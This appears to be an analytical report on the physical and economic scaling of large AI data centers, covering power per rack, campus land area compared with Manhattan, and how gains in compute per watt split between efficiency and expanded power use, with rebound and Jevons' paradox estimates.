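- **Memory.** *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (2025), a summary of a SemiAnalysis article, gives the GB200 3.85 times the 16-bit speed of Trainium2 but only 2.75 times its memory bandwidth. The GB200 needs about 2.5 times as much IT power, so its lead per watt is 54% in arithmetic and 10% in memory bandwidth.
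- **Cost.** Epoch AI's capital cost estimates can't show which approach is cheaper, because all three sites come to about $38 million per megawatt regardless of their chips.

The difference in memory matters most for work that spends more time moving data than calculating. According to the same summary, this describes Anthropic's *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates answers and learns from scores on them, but the article gives no workload data to support this. Nvidia's H20, the slower chip for China, is a more extreme case because it has more memory bandwidth than the H100. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, has an estimated 213,000 H20s and 169 MW of IT power, but only 189 H100-equivalents per megawatt (Globaia). That last figure would greatly understate the site's value for memory-limited work.

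Amazon's next 14 buildings at New Carlisle, due in 2028, should have about 1,045 H100-equivalents per megawatt with Trainium3, close to Colossus 2's current level. Microsoft's planned expansion next to Stargate Abilene would hold 193,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs with 672 MW of IT power, about 3.5 kW per chip. It would have 1.7 times Abilene's 8-bit computing capacity with fewer than half as many chips and 82% of the power, though the gain would be much smaller in 16-bit.

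## Floor space and land

Microsoft's expansion next to Stargate Abilene would have two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, compared with 103 MW for each building at Abilene itself. Chips that draw more power could let clusters grow without taking up more space, and this has partly happened inside the computer hall. From Summit to Abilene, power rose 63-fold, while the number of computing racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, rose 22-fold. Buildings and campuses have not saved space in this way.

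### Halls, buildings and campuses

The published area of a data center can refer to the hall, the building or the campus. The hall is the room that holds the racks. The building also contains electrical equipment, pumps and offices. The campus is the whole site, including outdoor cooling equipment, substations, parking lots and empty ground.

Summit's power per square meter depends on which floor area is counted. The machine took up 5,600 square feet (520 square meters), according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summit by the Numbers* (2018). Data Center Knowledge reports that the laboratory renovated 9,000 square feet for it. Summit's 13 MW is therefore 25 kW per square meter of the space the machine occupied, or 16 kW per square meter of the renovated space. The 13 MW is probably IT power, because Oak Ridge gives it as the heat that cooling water removes from the computer.

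The table uses IT power throughout. A hectare is 10,000 square meters, or about 2.5 acres.

| Site | Building area (m²) | Campus area (hectares) | IT power | Watts per m² of building | MW per hectare of campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 836 (renovated space only) | – | 13 MW | 15,600 | – |
| Colossus 1 | 73,000 | 39 | 340 MW | 4,700 | 8.7 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | 111,000 | 127 | 369 MW | 3,300 | 2.9 |
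| Stargate Abilene | 360,000 | 350 | 824 MW | 2,300 | 2.4 |
| New Carlisle, November 2026 | – | 486 (planned site) | 1,037 MW | – | 2.1 |
| New Carlisle, 2028 plan | – | 486 | 1,925 MW | – | 4.0 |
| Meta Hyperion, 2028 plan | 372,000 | 1,100 | 1,632 MW | 4,400 | 1.5 |

Summit's figure of 15,600 W covers a single room. The cooling towers and power equipment for that room were elsewhere at the laboratory, so the figure is not comparable with the others in its column.

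The Fairwater areas come from Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), which describes three buildings with 1.2 million square feet under their roofs on 315 acres. Lockwood, whose website catalogs AI data centers, says one of the three is a cooling plant, and Microsoft also describes a separate building for storage and general computing. The building with the GPUs must therefore have a higher density than the average of 3,300 W per square meter. But its racks stand on two floors, so the total floor area may be larger than the area under the roofs. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives the site's capacity as 337.6 MW, which would lower the average to about 3,000 W per square meter.

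The 1,200-acre figure for New Carlisle, also from Lockwood, covers the full site, but only 18 of the 32 planned buildings are operating, so the current 2.1 MW per hectare understates how densely Amazon builds. Hyperion has no chips in operation yet. Its building area is the "more than four million square feet" that Data Centre Magazine (2026) expects for up to nine buildings, and Meta may not need all of them for the power planned for 2028.

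Sources also differ on where a campus ends. Epoch AI's figure for Abilene matches a news report of 875 acres, but an Oracle fact sheet (2025) lists 1,100 acres. Using Oracle's figure would reduce Abilene's density from 2.4 to 1.9 MW per hectare.

### Power per rack

| Rack | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data center | – | About 10 kW |
| Four air-cooled H100 servers | 32 | 41 kW |
| Summit | 108 | Up to 59 kW |
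| Nvidia Blackwell | 72 | 130–140 kW |
| Nvidia Rubin | 72 | About 200–240 kW |

The figure for ordinary racks comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and the figure for Summit comes from WikiChip. The H100 row is four times the 10.2 kW rating of a standard server.

A rack of 72 Blackwell GB200s draws an estimated 132 kW, based on 1.2 kW per GB200 and Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.53 for the rest of the server. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kW per rack and about 1,360 kW per row, which implies about ten racks per row. The same multiplier gives 198 kW for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at their lower power setting, and the higher setting adds about 20%. In 2025, Nvidia announced a 600 kW rack for Rubin Ultra, a later version of the chip.

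A Blackwell rack draws about 14 times as much power as an ordinary rack, but only 2.4 times as much as a Summit rack, which is growth of about 13% a year between 2018 and 2025. Summit had 108 GPUs in each rack, while Blackwell has 72. The increase in power has therefore come from chips that draw more power and the equipment that supports them, not from more chips per rack.

### Short cables and liquid cooling

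Designers put chips close together mainly because the fastest connections between them are short. At Fairwater, each GPU's links to other GPUs in its rack are nine times as fast as its links to GPUs in other racks. The links inside the rack use copper cables, which can carry data at such speeds for only a few meters. The more chips a rack holds, the more of the training traffic can stay on the fast links.

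The distance between racks also matters. A signal in a cable travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so it takes one microsecond to cross a 200-meter hall. Chips that work in step incur this small delay repeatedly. Microsoft put the Fairwater racks on two floors so that cables could run up and down as well as along the hall. It says shorter cables also improve bandwidth and reliability and cost less.

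Putting so much power in one cabinet makes air cooling impractical. If air warmed by 10°C while passing through a 140 kW rack, removing the heat would take almost 12 cubic meters of air per second, moving through the front of the cabinet at about 30 kilometers per hour. Water that warmed by the same amount would need to flow at only 3.3 liters per second, because it absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air.

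In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips and passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the building. Liquid cooling alone does not explain the increase since 2018, because Summit also used water, at more than 4,000 gallons a minute.

### What takes up the land

The racks take up very little floor space. Abilene's 403,200 GPUs fill 5,600 racks, and each rack stands on about half a square meter. Together the racks cover about 2,800 square meters, or 0.8% of the area of the eight buildings. The rest is for aisles, network equipment, power supplies, piping and offices.

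The buildings cover only about 10% of the campus at Abilene and 9% at Fairwater. Fitting the same equipment into half the floor area at Abilene would have saved 18 hectares, or 5% of the campus.

Dense racks also need large cooling equipment outdoors. Fairwater's 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cover about 5,000 square meters. Epoch AI's compute estimate in *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* implies about 2,450 GPU racks there, so the fans take up roughly four times as much ground as the racks.

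Power equipment also needs land. Epoch AI identified two substations at Abilene, with capacities of 200 MW and 1 GW, and an on-site gas power plant. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* show that the site's owner has added a third substation and large cooling towers since early 2025. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts generating capacity at about 198 MW for Colossus 1 and 1,300 MW for Colossus 2.

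Some of the land a data center depends on is far from the campus. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* describes a 250 MW solar project in another county, which the company is supporting to match part of Fairwater's fossil-fuel electricity use. At a typical two hectares or more per megawatt, the solar farm would cover at least 500 hectares, about four times the area of the first Fairwater campus.

Owners have little financial reason to save land. Even at $50,000 an acre, Abilene's 875 acres would cost $44 million, about 0.1% of the site's estimated capital cost of $31 billion. Spare land also leaves room for expansion. New Carlisle's owner can nearly double the site's power by 2028 without expanding the campus onto new land.

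New Carlisle also shows that the cooling method has little effect on the size of a campus. The site is air-cooled and has 14 buildings still to come, yet it already has nearly as much power per hectare as Abilene, which is liquid-cooled.

### A fifth of Manhattan

In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that the largest AI data center campuses would soon be a fifth the size of Manhattan. It based the comparison on Hyperion, which it measured at 11 square kilometers. Manhattan has about 59 square kilometers of land, so the share is about 19%.

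Epoch AI measured Colossus 1, Abilene and Hyperion, three sites it considered notable. Its researchers traced the edge of each campus on free satellite images and used a mapping tool to calculate the area. Builders usually clear the land first, which leaves a visible boundary, and earlier images helped to confirm it. The researchers then checked the results against blueprints and company statements. A construction company had described Hyperion as five miles long and one mile wide, but Epoch AI estimated its area at 4.2 square miles because the site is missing part of that rectangle's western edge.

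The outlines follow property lines only approximately. They include substations next to a data center but leave out power plants farther away. They also show the land set aside for a project, which may be much more than the owner uses at first.

Other sources put Hyperion's original site at between 7.8 and 9.1 square kilometers, or 13–15% of Manhattan's area. Meta has since bought about 1,400 acres next to its original 2,250 (Fortune, 2026), bringing the total to 14.8 square kilometers, or a quarter of Manhattan's area.

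Hyperion's planned 2028 power would average only 1.1 MW per hectare over this larger site. Meta says the cluster will eventually reach 5 GW, which would raise the average to 3.4 MW per hectare. However, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence so far that the Louisiana site alone will reach 5 GW.

### Area compared with power

Floor space in the halls has probably grown more slowly than power. Summit had 256 computing racks and Abilene has 5,600. On a log scale, the increase in the number of racks accounts for about 74% of the growth in power, and the increase in power per rack for the other 26%. The difference is larger when measured from 2012, when Google used 1,000 servers that would have filled 30 to 60 ordinary racks. Since then, power has grown by a factor of 1,400 to 2,700, but the number of racks by a factor of only 90 to 190. The number of racks is an imperfect measure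 of floor area, because a hall with 140 kW racks may need wider aisles and more room for pipes.

Abilene has 2.4 times as much power as Colossus 1, but 4.9 times the building area and 9 times the land. Colossus 1 is an unusual baseline, though, because xAI put it in a former appliance factory and filled the building in stages. Its power rose from 139 MW in September 2024 to 340 MW now, all in the same main building.

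The largest sites have gained floor space by adding buildings, and the individual buildings are not unusually large. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that the largest data center building in 2010, in Chicago, had 1.1 million square feet. It was more than twice as large as one Abilene building and 40% larger than the main building at Colossus 1.

Apart from Colossus 1, the operating campuses all have between 2.1 and 2.9 MW per hectare, which suggests that land has grown roughly in proportion to power. Plans for other sites support this. Oracle lists more than 4,800 acres and over 5.5 gigawatts for Abilene, its proposed expansion and three further sites for OpenAI, or about 2.8 MW per hectare. This is close to the 2.7 that Oracle's figures give for Abilene alone. Oracle's figures appear to cover facility power.

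Power density may rise somewhat as owners fill their land. New Carlisle would reach 4.0 MW per hectare in 2028. Fairwater would reach 4.3 if Microsoft built everything planned for 2028 on its first 315 acres and the 1,000 acres that Baxtel says Microsoft has approval to add. Fairwater's density would stay at 2.9 if the site took up all 1,900 acres that Microsoft has bought in the area, according to Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant*.

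These sites are too few to support an annual growth rate for area. Only Colossus 1, Fairwater and Abilene have figures for buildings, land and operating power, and all three opened between August 2024 and April 2026. Their power per hectare varies almost fourfold, mostly because of the kind of site each developer chose. Estimating how density changes over time would require many more campuses, measured the same way and at the same stage of construction.

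## How much of the efficiency gain went into scale

The owners of the largest AI training clusters have used all of the gain in compute per watt to do more computation, and have also increased the clusters' power use. Since 2019, better efficiency has accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the growth in the clusters' computing speed, and greater power use for the rest.

This split is an accounting breakdown, so it does not show whether better chips led the owners to build larger clusters.

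### Summit and Colossus 1

Summit had 27,648 V100s, which run at 125 TFLOP/s each at 16-bit precision. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025, at 989 TFLOP/s each.

| | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus 1, March 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit compute | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 57× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23× |
| Compute per watt | 0.27 TFLOP/s | 0.66 TFLOP/s | 2.5× |

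A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. That figure conflicts with the number of chips, the table in the same paper and the statement that Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance.

An owner with the newer chips could have matched Summit's speed or its power use instead of building something as large as Colossus 1. The next table compares these options, and its last row shows the power Colossus 1's speed would have required at Summit's efficiency.

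| Cluster | Chips | Compute (FLOP/s) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 27,648 V100s | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 13 MW |
| Summit's compute, newer chips | 3,500 H100s | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2 MW |
| Summit's power, newer chips | 8,700 H100s | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 13 MW |
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 300 MW |
| Colossus 1's compute, older chips | 1.6 million V100s | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 740 MW |

Colossus 1 needed 60% less power than an equally fast cluster of V100s would have, but 23 times as much as Summit did.

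The 2.5-fold gain in efficiency may be too low because it compares a reported power figure for Summit with a calculated one for Colossus 1. Using calculated figures for both gives a 3.8-fold gain. Summit's compute would then need 5.5 MW on Colossus 1, hardly more than the earlier estimate, but Colossus 1's compute would need about 1,200 MW at Summit's efficiency, up from the earlier estimate of 740 MW.

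The calculated figure is also flawed, because its hardware overhead of 2.03 comes from an H100 server, while Summit's reported 13 MW is only 1.57 times the rated power of its GPUs. The true gain is probably between 2.5 and 3.8 times.

### Dividing the growth

Compute rose 57-fold because efficiency rose 2.5-fold and power rose 23-fold. Splitting the added FLOP/s between the two factors gives different answers depending on which change is counted first.

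Suppose Summit's owner had first installed chips with 2.5 times the efficiency and then expanded the power supply 23-fold. The new chips would have added 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 3% of the total increase. If the expansion had come first, the new chips would have added 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 61% of the increase. Log shares give the same answer in either order:

ln 2.48 / ln 57.2 ≈ 22%

Power accounts for the other 78%. Using calculated power for both clusters raises efficiency's share to 33%.

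Efficiency and power rose at different times. The table follows the leading cluster in the data from Summit to Colossus 1.

| Leading cluster | Compute (FLOP/s) | Power | TFLOP/s per watt | Efficiency's log share since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2019 | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 13 MW | 0.27 | – |
| Frontier, 2022 | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 40 MW | 0.36 | 21% |
| Meta's H100 cluster, 2024 | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 40 MW | 0.61 | 100% |
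| Colossus 1, 2025 | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 300 MW | 0.66 | 4% |

Meta's cluster was 69% faster than Frontier on about the same power, so its entire lead came from efficiency. Colossus 1 then used eight times as many chips of the same generation as Meta's cluster, and almost all of its added speed came from using more power. The small difference in efficiency between these two clusters is mostly due to rounding.

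A share based on two clusters therefore depends heavily on which two are chosen, so trends across many systems are a better guide. Comparing Frontier with Meta's cluster would suggest that efficiency explains everything, while comparing Meta's cluster with Colossus 1 would suggest it explains almost nothing.

| What grew | Compute growth per year | Efficiency | Power | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
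| Leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 32% | 68% | – |
| Record sites since August 2024 | 3.3× | 30% | 70% | – |
| Training runs, EPRI's example | 4× | 24% | 59% | 17% |

### Leading clusters

For the leading clusters, compute per watt rose 1.34 times a year and compute 2.5 times:

ln 1.34 / ln 2.5 ≈ 32%

That leaves 68% for power. But the measured growth in power, 2.0 times a year, would give power a share of 76%. The two shares would then add up to 108%, because the researchers fitted each trend separately. Dividing compute growth of 2.5 times a year by efficiency growth of 1.34 times a year gives power growth of 1.87 times a year instead of 2.0. Efficiency's share is 32% if its own trend is right and 24% if the power trend is right. Combining opposite ends of the 90% intervals for compute and efficiency gives a wider range, 22–41%.

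With power split into chip count and power per chip, the growth in compute has three parts:

- 50% from using more chips
- 19% from more power per chip
- 31% from more compute per watt

Efficiency's share of the growth in speed also depends on how quickly an owner can add power. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year for companies and 1.9 for governments and universities. They did not report separate efficiency trends, but if both groups gained 34% a year, efficiency would account for 29% of the growth for companies and 46% for governments and universities, because the companies added power faster.

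### Record sites

Since mid-2024, the record for compute at one site has doubled every 7 months and the record for power every 10 months. At those rates, compute would double ten times in 70 months and power seven times. Measured in doublings, more power therefore accounts for 70% of the growth in compute, and better efficiency (more compute per unit of power) accounts for 30%.

These rates imply that compute per watt grew about 43% a year, faster than in the leading clusters. However, different sites often hold the compute and power records. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI's compute data, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta took the compute record with the equivalent of 370,000 H100s. It had 321 MW of IT power. New Carlisle held the power record with 398 MW but had the equivalent of only 300,000 H100s.

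Dividing one record by the other gives 930 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but Fairwater Atlanta had about 1,150 and New Carlisle about 750. The ratio does not describe any real site, and it can grow because chips improve or because a different site takes one of the records.

Comparing Colossus 1 with Colossus 2 avoids this problem, because each compute figure is matched with the same site's power. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-equivalents and 278 MW in March 2025, and Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW in Epoch AI's latest figures. Compute grew 7.4-fold, power 4.5-fold and compute per megawatt 1.65-fold. Efficiency accounts for 25% of the growth in compute and power for 75%, close to the split for the two sets of records.

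The uncertainty in the record trends is much larger than the gap between these results. Epoch AI's range for yearly compute growth is 2.3 to 5.1 times. If power grew 2.3 times a year, efficiency's share would be zero at the low end of that range and 49% at the high end.

Epoch AI derives the compute of most sites from their power, so an error in the power figure for one of these sites doesn't change its efficiency figure. This makes the split less sensitive to power errors, but it also means that efficiency's 30% share depends partly on an assumption about which chips are at the sites.

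At projected sites, efficiency would contribute more than scale to the growth in compute, reversing the split. Epoch AI expected in June that Meta Hyperion would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, and its November ranking lists the site with 1,632 MW of planned IT power. That is 2.5 times the compute of Colossus 2 today on 1.3 times the power, so efficiency would account for about 70% of the growth. Meta would need a newer generation of chips to reach the projected compute per megawatt, which is nearly twice that of Colossus 2.

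### Longer training runs

A training run has a third factor, its duration:

**Training compute = power × compute per watt × duration**

This assumes that the cluster achieves a constant fraction of its peak speed. Rearranging the equation and replacing each quantity with its yearly growth gives the formula that EPRI uses:

**Power growth = compute growth / (duration growth × efficiency growth)**

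In EPRI's example, training compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, the duration of training runs by 1.26 and efficiency by 1.4, so power grows by 2.27. On a log scale, power accounts for 59% of the growth in compute, efficiency for 24% and longer runs for 17%. Excluding duration, computing speed grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year (4 / 1.26). On the same scale, power accounts for 71% of that growth and efficiency for 29%, almost the same split as for clusters and sites.

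Longer runs reduce the power a developer needs but not the energy, because a smaller cluster draws power for longer. Only better efficiency slows the growth of both. In EPRI's example, the power of the largest runs grows 2.27 times a year and their length grows 1.26 times, so their energy grows about 2.9 times.

The example combines figures for different groups of models. The 26% growth in duration comes from a broad set of notable models since 2010. EPRI reports that among frontier models, duration has grown about 50% a year since 2018. Training compute grew 4.2 times a year over the same period, and the power of the largest runs 2.2 times. The efficiency growth that would fit these three rates is:

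4.2 / (1.5 × 2.2) ≈ 1.27

That is 27% a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range of 26–40% for chips. Power would then account for 55% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 28% and efficiency for 17%.

Estimates of how quickly training runs have grown longer differ because developers disclose the length of few runs. Pilz and colleagues cite 1.4-fold annual growth in duration for the ten largest runs between 2019 and 2025. They estimate that the computing speed needed for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives annual growth in training compute of about 4.8-fold, within the usual range of 4 to 5.

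GPT-4 and Grok 3 show how the factors combine in practice. EPRI puts Grok 3's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 times GPT-4's. Power rose from 22 to 150 MW, or 6.8-fold. GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and Grok 3 for perhaps 120, an increase of about 1.26 times. The rest of the growth is:

20 / (6.8 × 1.26) ≈ 2.3

Power accounts for 64% of the growth between the GPT-4 and Grok 3 training runs, and duration for 8%. The other 28% includes chip efficiency, utilization and any errors in the estimates. By Nvidia's ratings, the H100s that trained Grok 3 do 1.8 times as much 16-bit computation per watt as the A100s that trained GPT-4. Better utilization could explain the remaining factor of about 1.3, but so could errors, since neither developer published full details.

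Duration will contribute less if runs approach a practical limit. At 26% growth a year, run length would rise from 100 days to 400 in six years. At the slower rates of duration growth in EPRI's forecast, power's log share would be between 58% and 73%, depending on how fast efficiency improves.

That assumes developers would build larger clusters to compensate. Epoch AI calls this the main uncertainty about whether power use will grow faster than its historical trend.

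### Number formats and actual draw

The choice of number format can change the share attributed to efficiency by more than ten percentage points. A shorter format raises a chip's speed without changing its rated power, so the whole increase counts as an efficiency gain.

The comparison of Summit and Colossus 1 uses 16-bit speeds for both. If Summit trained in 16-bit and Colossus 1 in 8-bit, compute would grow 114-fold instead of 57-fold, and compute per watt would grow 5-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Efficiency's share of the growth in compute would rise from 22% to 34%.

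Each trend avoids some of this problem by using one format, 16-bit for leading clusters and usually 8-bit for record sites. But a single format leaves out gains that developers made by changing format, or includes gains that some developers did not use. EPRI's forecast assumes a move to 8-bit, which raises efficiency's share of a 4.2-fold yearly increase in training compute from 20% to 29%.

All these figures also use power capacity instead of actual draw. This doesn't affect the growth figures if clusters draw the same fraction of their capacity at the start and end of the period. If Summit had drawn an average of 60% of its capacity and Colossus 1 had drawn 80%, the two ends of Epoch AI's typical range, power would have grown 31-fold instead of 23-fold, and its share of the growth in peak compute would be 85% instead of 78%. If the two percentages were swapped, the share would be 71%.

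The same error matters more over a short period because total growth is smaller. For the record sites, a change from 60% to 80% over less than two years would move the shares by about 13 percentage points.

Power would still account for more than half of the growth in speed between Summit and Colossus 1 even if Colossus 1 trained in 8-bit and used a smaller fraction of its power capacity than Summit did.

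### Rebound

Another way to express the result is as a *rebound*, the part of an expected saving that greater use cancels:

**Rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving**

The expected saving is how much power would fall if compute stayed the same. A rebound of 0% means that power fell by the full expected saving, 100% means that it did not change, and anything above 100% means that it rose.

At the trend rate for leading clusters, compute per watt rises 1.34 times in a year. A cluster that needed 100 MW could therefore be replaced by an equally fast one that needs about 75 MW, for an expected saving of 25 MW. Instead, the power of the leading clusters doubles. The actual saving is 100 − 200, or −100 MW:

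1 − (−100 / 25.4) ≈ 4.9, or 490%

Between Summit and Colossus 1, the expected saving was 13 − 5.2, or 7.8 MW, and the actual saving was 13 − 300, or −287 MW:

1 − (−287 / 7.8) ≈ 38, or 3,800%

The second figure is almost eight times the first because the two periods differ in length, even though power grew more slowly between these two clusters than the trend rate. The next table applies the same trend rates to a 100 MW cluster over different periods.

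| Period | Power needed for the original compute | Actual power | Rebound | Efficiency's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98 MW | 106 MW | 350% | 30% |
| 1 year | 75 MW | 200 MW | 490% | 30% |
| 3 years | 42 MW | 800 MW | 1,300% | 30% |
| 6 years | 17 MW | 6,400 MW | 7,700% | 30% |

The expected saving can never exceed the original 100 MW, but the increase in power has no limit, so the rebound keeps growing even at constant yearly rates. The log share stays the same because the logarithms of efficiency and compute both grow in proportion to time. It is 30% here instead of 32% because the rates for power and efficiency together imply that compute grows by a factor of 2.68 a year, slightly more than the measured 2.5.

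Over very short periods, the rebound approaches ln 2.68 / ln 1.34, or about 340%, the inverse of efficiency's log share. A rebound figure for a fast-growing technology means little without the period it covers.

The choice of baseline matters even more than the choice of period. The 3,800% figure is based on the assumption that, without better chips, the owner would have wanted only as much compute as Summit had, so all later growth counts as a response to efficiency. But if xAI would have built a cluster as fast as Colossus 1 even with only V100s, that cluster would have needed 740 MW. Better chips would then have reduced the power needed to 300 MW, exactly the expected saving, and the rebound would be 0% using the same measurements of the same two clusters.

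## Did better efficiency cause the larger clusters?

Better compute per watt on its own probably caused little of the growth in the largest clusters, because electricity is a small part of their cost. But the chips that saved power also made computation cheaper, which gave developers a stronger reason to buy more of it. The size of this effect can vary widely depending on what developers would have built otherwise, as three simple cases show.

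### What held growth back

From 2019 to 2025, the computing speed of the leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their compute per watt by a factor of 1.34, so their power use grew by a factor of about 1.87 a year. If compute per watt had stayed at its 2019 level, computing speed and power use would have grown at the same rate. That rate would have depended on what was limiting growth.

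Suppose developers wanted 2.5 times as much compute each year regardless of the power it needed, perhaps to keep up with rivals. Without the efficiency gains, power use would also have grown 2.5-fold each year, and after six years the leading clusters would have needed 5.8 times as much power as they actually did. In this case, the efficiency gains didn't lead developers to use any more compute, so the rebound is 0%.

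If owners could not have increased their power by more than a factor of 1.87 each year, then without the efficiency gains their compute would also have grown by only that factor. In that case, they used the whole gain for extra compute, and the rebound is 100%.

If budgets were the limit, more efficient chips led to larger clusters only by making compute cheaper. The effect then depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose energy is 5% of the cost of compute and the elasticity is 2. Cutting the energy per operation by 1% lowers the cost of compute by 0.05%, so developers buy 0.1% more of it. The extra purchases cancel a tenth of the energy saving, for a rebound of 10%:

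**Rebound ≈ energy share of cost × price elasticity of demand**

The formula is accurate for small changes. For a full year's gain of 34%, the exact rebound is about 8%.

| What limited growth | Yearly growth in compute and power without the gains | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Neither power nor its cost | 2.5× | 0% |
| Budgets (5% energy share, elasticity of 2) | 2.44× | 8% |
| Power | 1.87× | 100% |

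If buyers have a strictly fixed budget, they spend the same amount at any price, so the elasticity is 1 and the rebound would be only 5%. For better compute per watt to increase power use, the elasticity would have to be above 20.

Two things make the effect larger than this. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the power-related share of the cost would be about 28% if all the capital costs outside the IT hardware, such as cooling equipment, also scaled with power. An elasticity of 2 would then give a rebound of 56%. The energy share would also have grown if only compute per watt had stopped improving, because hardware would have kept getting cheaper while each operation used as much electricity as before. A 5% share in 2019 would have become about 22% six years later.

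Power was probably not the main limit for most of this period. GPT-4's training cluster needed 22 MW, slightly less than Tianhe-2 had in 2013. Later clusters came closer to the limits of local grids. Colossus 1's first phase drew power equal to 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand, and its owner ran gas generators while waiting for more grid power, according to EPRI. The owner still doubled the number of chips, and EPRI treats the industry's plans for even larger sites as some evidence that power was not yet limiting how fast clusters grew.

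Chip supply can also be a limit. Smith and colleagues report that a shortage of dies currently constrains the accelerator market. If the number of dies is fixed, a cluster's power depends on how much each die draws, so chip designers largely decide whether a gain in efficiency becomes extra speed or lower power. Between the V100 and the H100, Nvidia chose speed and raised the power of each die from 300 W to 700 W.

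### Cheaper compute from the same chips

The budget case assumes that a new chip saves energy but costs as much per operation as the old one. In the leading clusters, compute per dollar rose 32% a year, almost as fast as compute per watt. Smaller transistors, matrix units and shorter number formats contributed to both gains, so it is hard to imagine one without the other.

When both improve at the same rate, the whole cost of compute falls as fast as the energy it needs. The energy share then drops out of the formula:

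**Rebound ≈ price elasticity of demand**

At an elasticity of 1, purchases of compute grow as fast as efficiency, and power use doesn't change. Above 1, power use rises. Economists call this *Jevons' paradox*, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more economically would increase the amount burned. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him calling the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas".

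The next table applies this to the leading clusters. It treats the yearly gain in compute per dollar as a fall in price and shows how much of the 2.5-fold growth in compute would be due to other causes.

| Elasticity | Compute growth due to lower prices | Effect on power | Compute growth due to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15× | −14% | 2.2× |
| 1 | 1.32× | −1% | 1.9× |
| 2 | 1.74× | +30% | 1.4× |
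| 3.3 | 2.5× | +87% | None |

Better chips would have caused all the growth only if the elasticity were about 3.3. At an elasticity of 1, they would have had almost no effect on power, and hardware budgets would have nearly doubled every year for other reasons, such as growing revenue or investors' confidence in AI.

Scaling laws suggest an elasticity close to 1 for training, if a better model is worth more to its developer in proportion to the reduction in its loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the value of one more unit of compute is proportional to C^(−1.05), where C is the compute already used. The developer keeps buying until that value falls to the price p, which gives:

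**C ∝ p^(−1/1.05)**

The elasticity is 1/1.05, or 0.95. When the price halves, the developer buys 1.94 times as much compute and spends slightly less in total.

A model's value may not follow its loss so smoothly, though. A small improvement could let a model do a job that customers will pay for, or put its developer ahead of a rival. EPRI similarly suggests that better efficiency in general could make higher capabilities attainable and so encourage more scaling. The elasticity would then be above 0.95, at least for a time.

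### Measured responses to price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how demand for running finished models responds to price. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay by the token to use models from many companies.

Better models cost more and also attract more users, which can hide the effect of price. Without a control for the model, the estimated elasticity was only 0.55. It rose to 1.11 in a comparison of the prices that different companies charged for the same open-source model on the same day, based on 32,539 daily observations. The standard error of 0.22 gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

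Even this figure overstates the response of the whole market, because a company that cuts its price takes customers from others selling the same model. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons' paradox is unlikely in the short run. They say the effect could be larger over several years, because companies take time to decide how to use AI.

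In their price data, which cover a longer period, the price of using a model at GPT-4's level fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. Buyers used much of the gain to get better models instead of lower bills, much as cluster owners used more efficient chips to build faster clusters.

Two other studies use OpenRouter data. Lisk (2026) measured switching between products and found that users mostly switch from one open-source product to another or from one proprietary product to another. For the ten most-used products, a 1% rise in one product's price increased the use of another in the same group by about 0.13% on average. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens, describes total demand as inelastic (an elasticity below 1). It reports some evidence of Jevons' paradox among cheap, fast models, which developers built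 into many more products as prices fell.

A promotion in 2026 seems to show a stronger response. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes how OpenAI discounted two new models, Luna and Terra, from July 27 to August 14. Use of Luna, which was 90% off for most of that time, rose 13.8-fold. Use of Terra, at 60% off, rose 5.6-fold. Those increases imply elasticities of 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

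However, about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies' models. Both models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the promotion began, so their use might have grown quickly anyway. After the promotion ended, their daily use averaged 1.38 times the level during it, even though prices had gone up.

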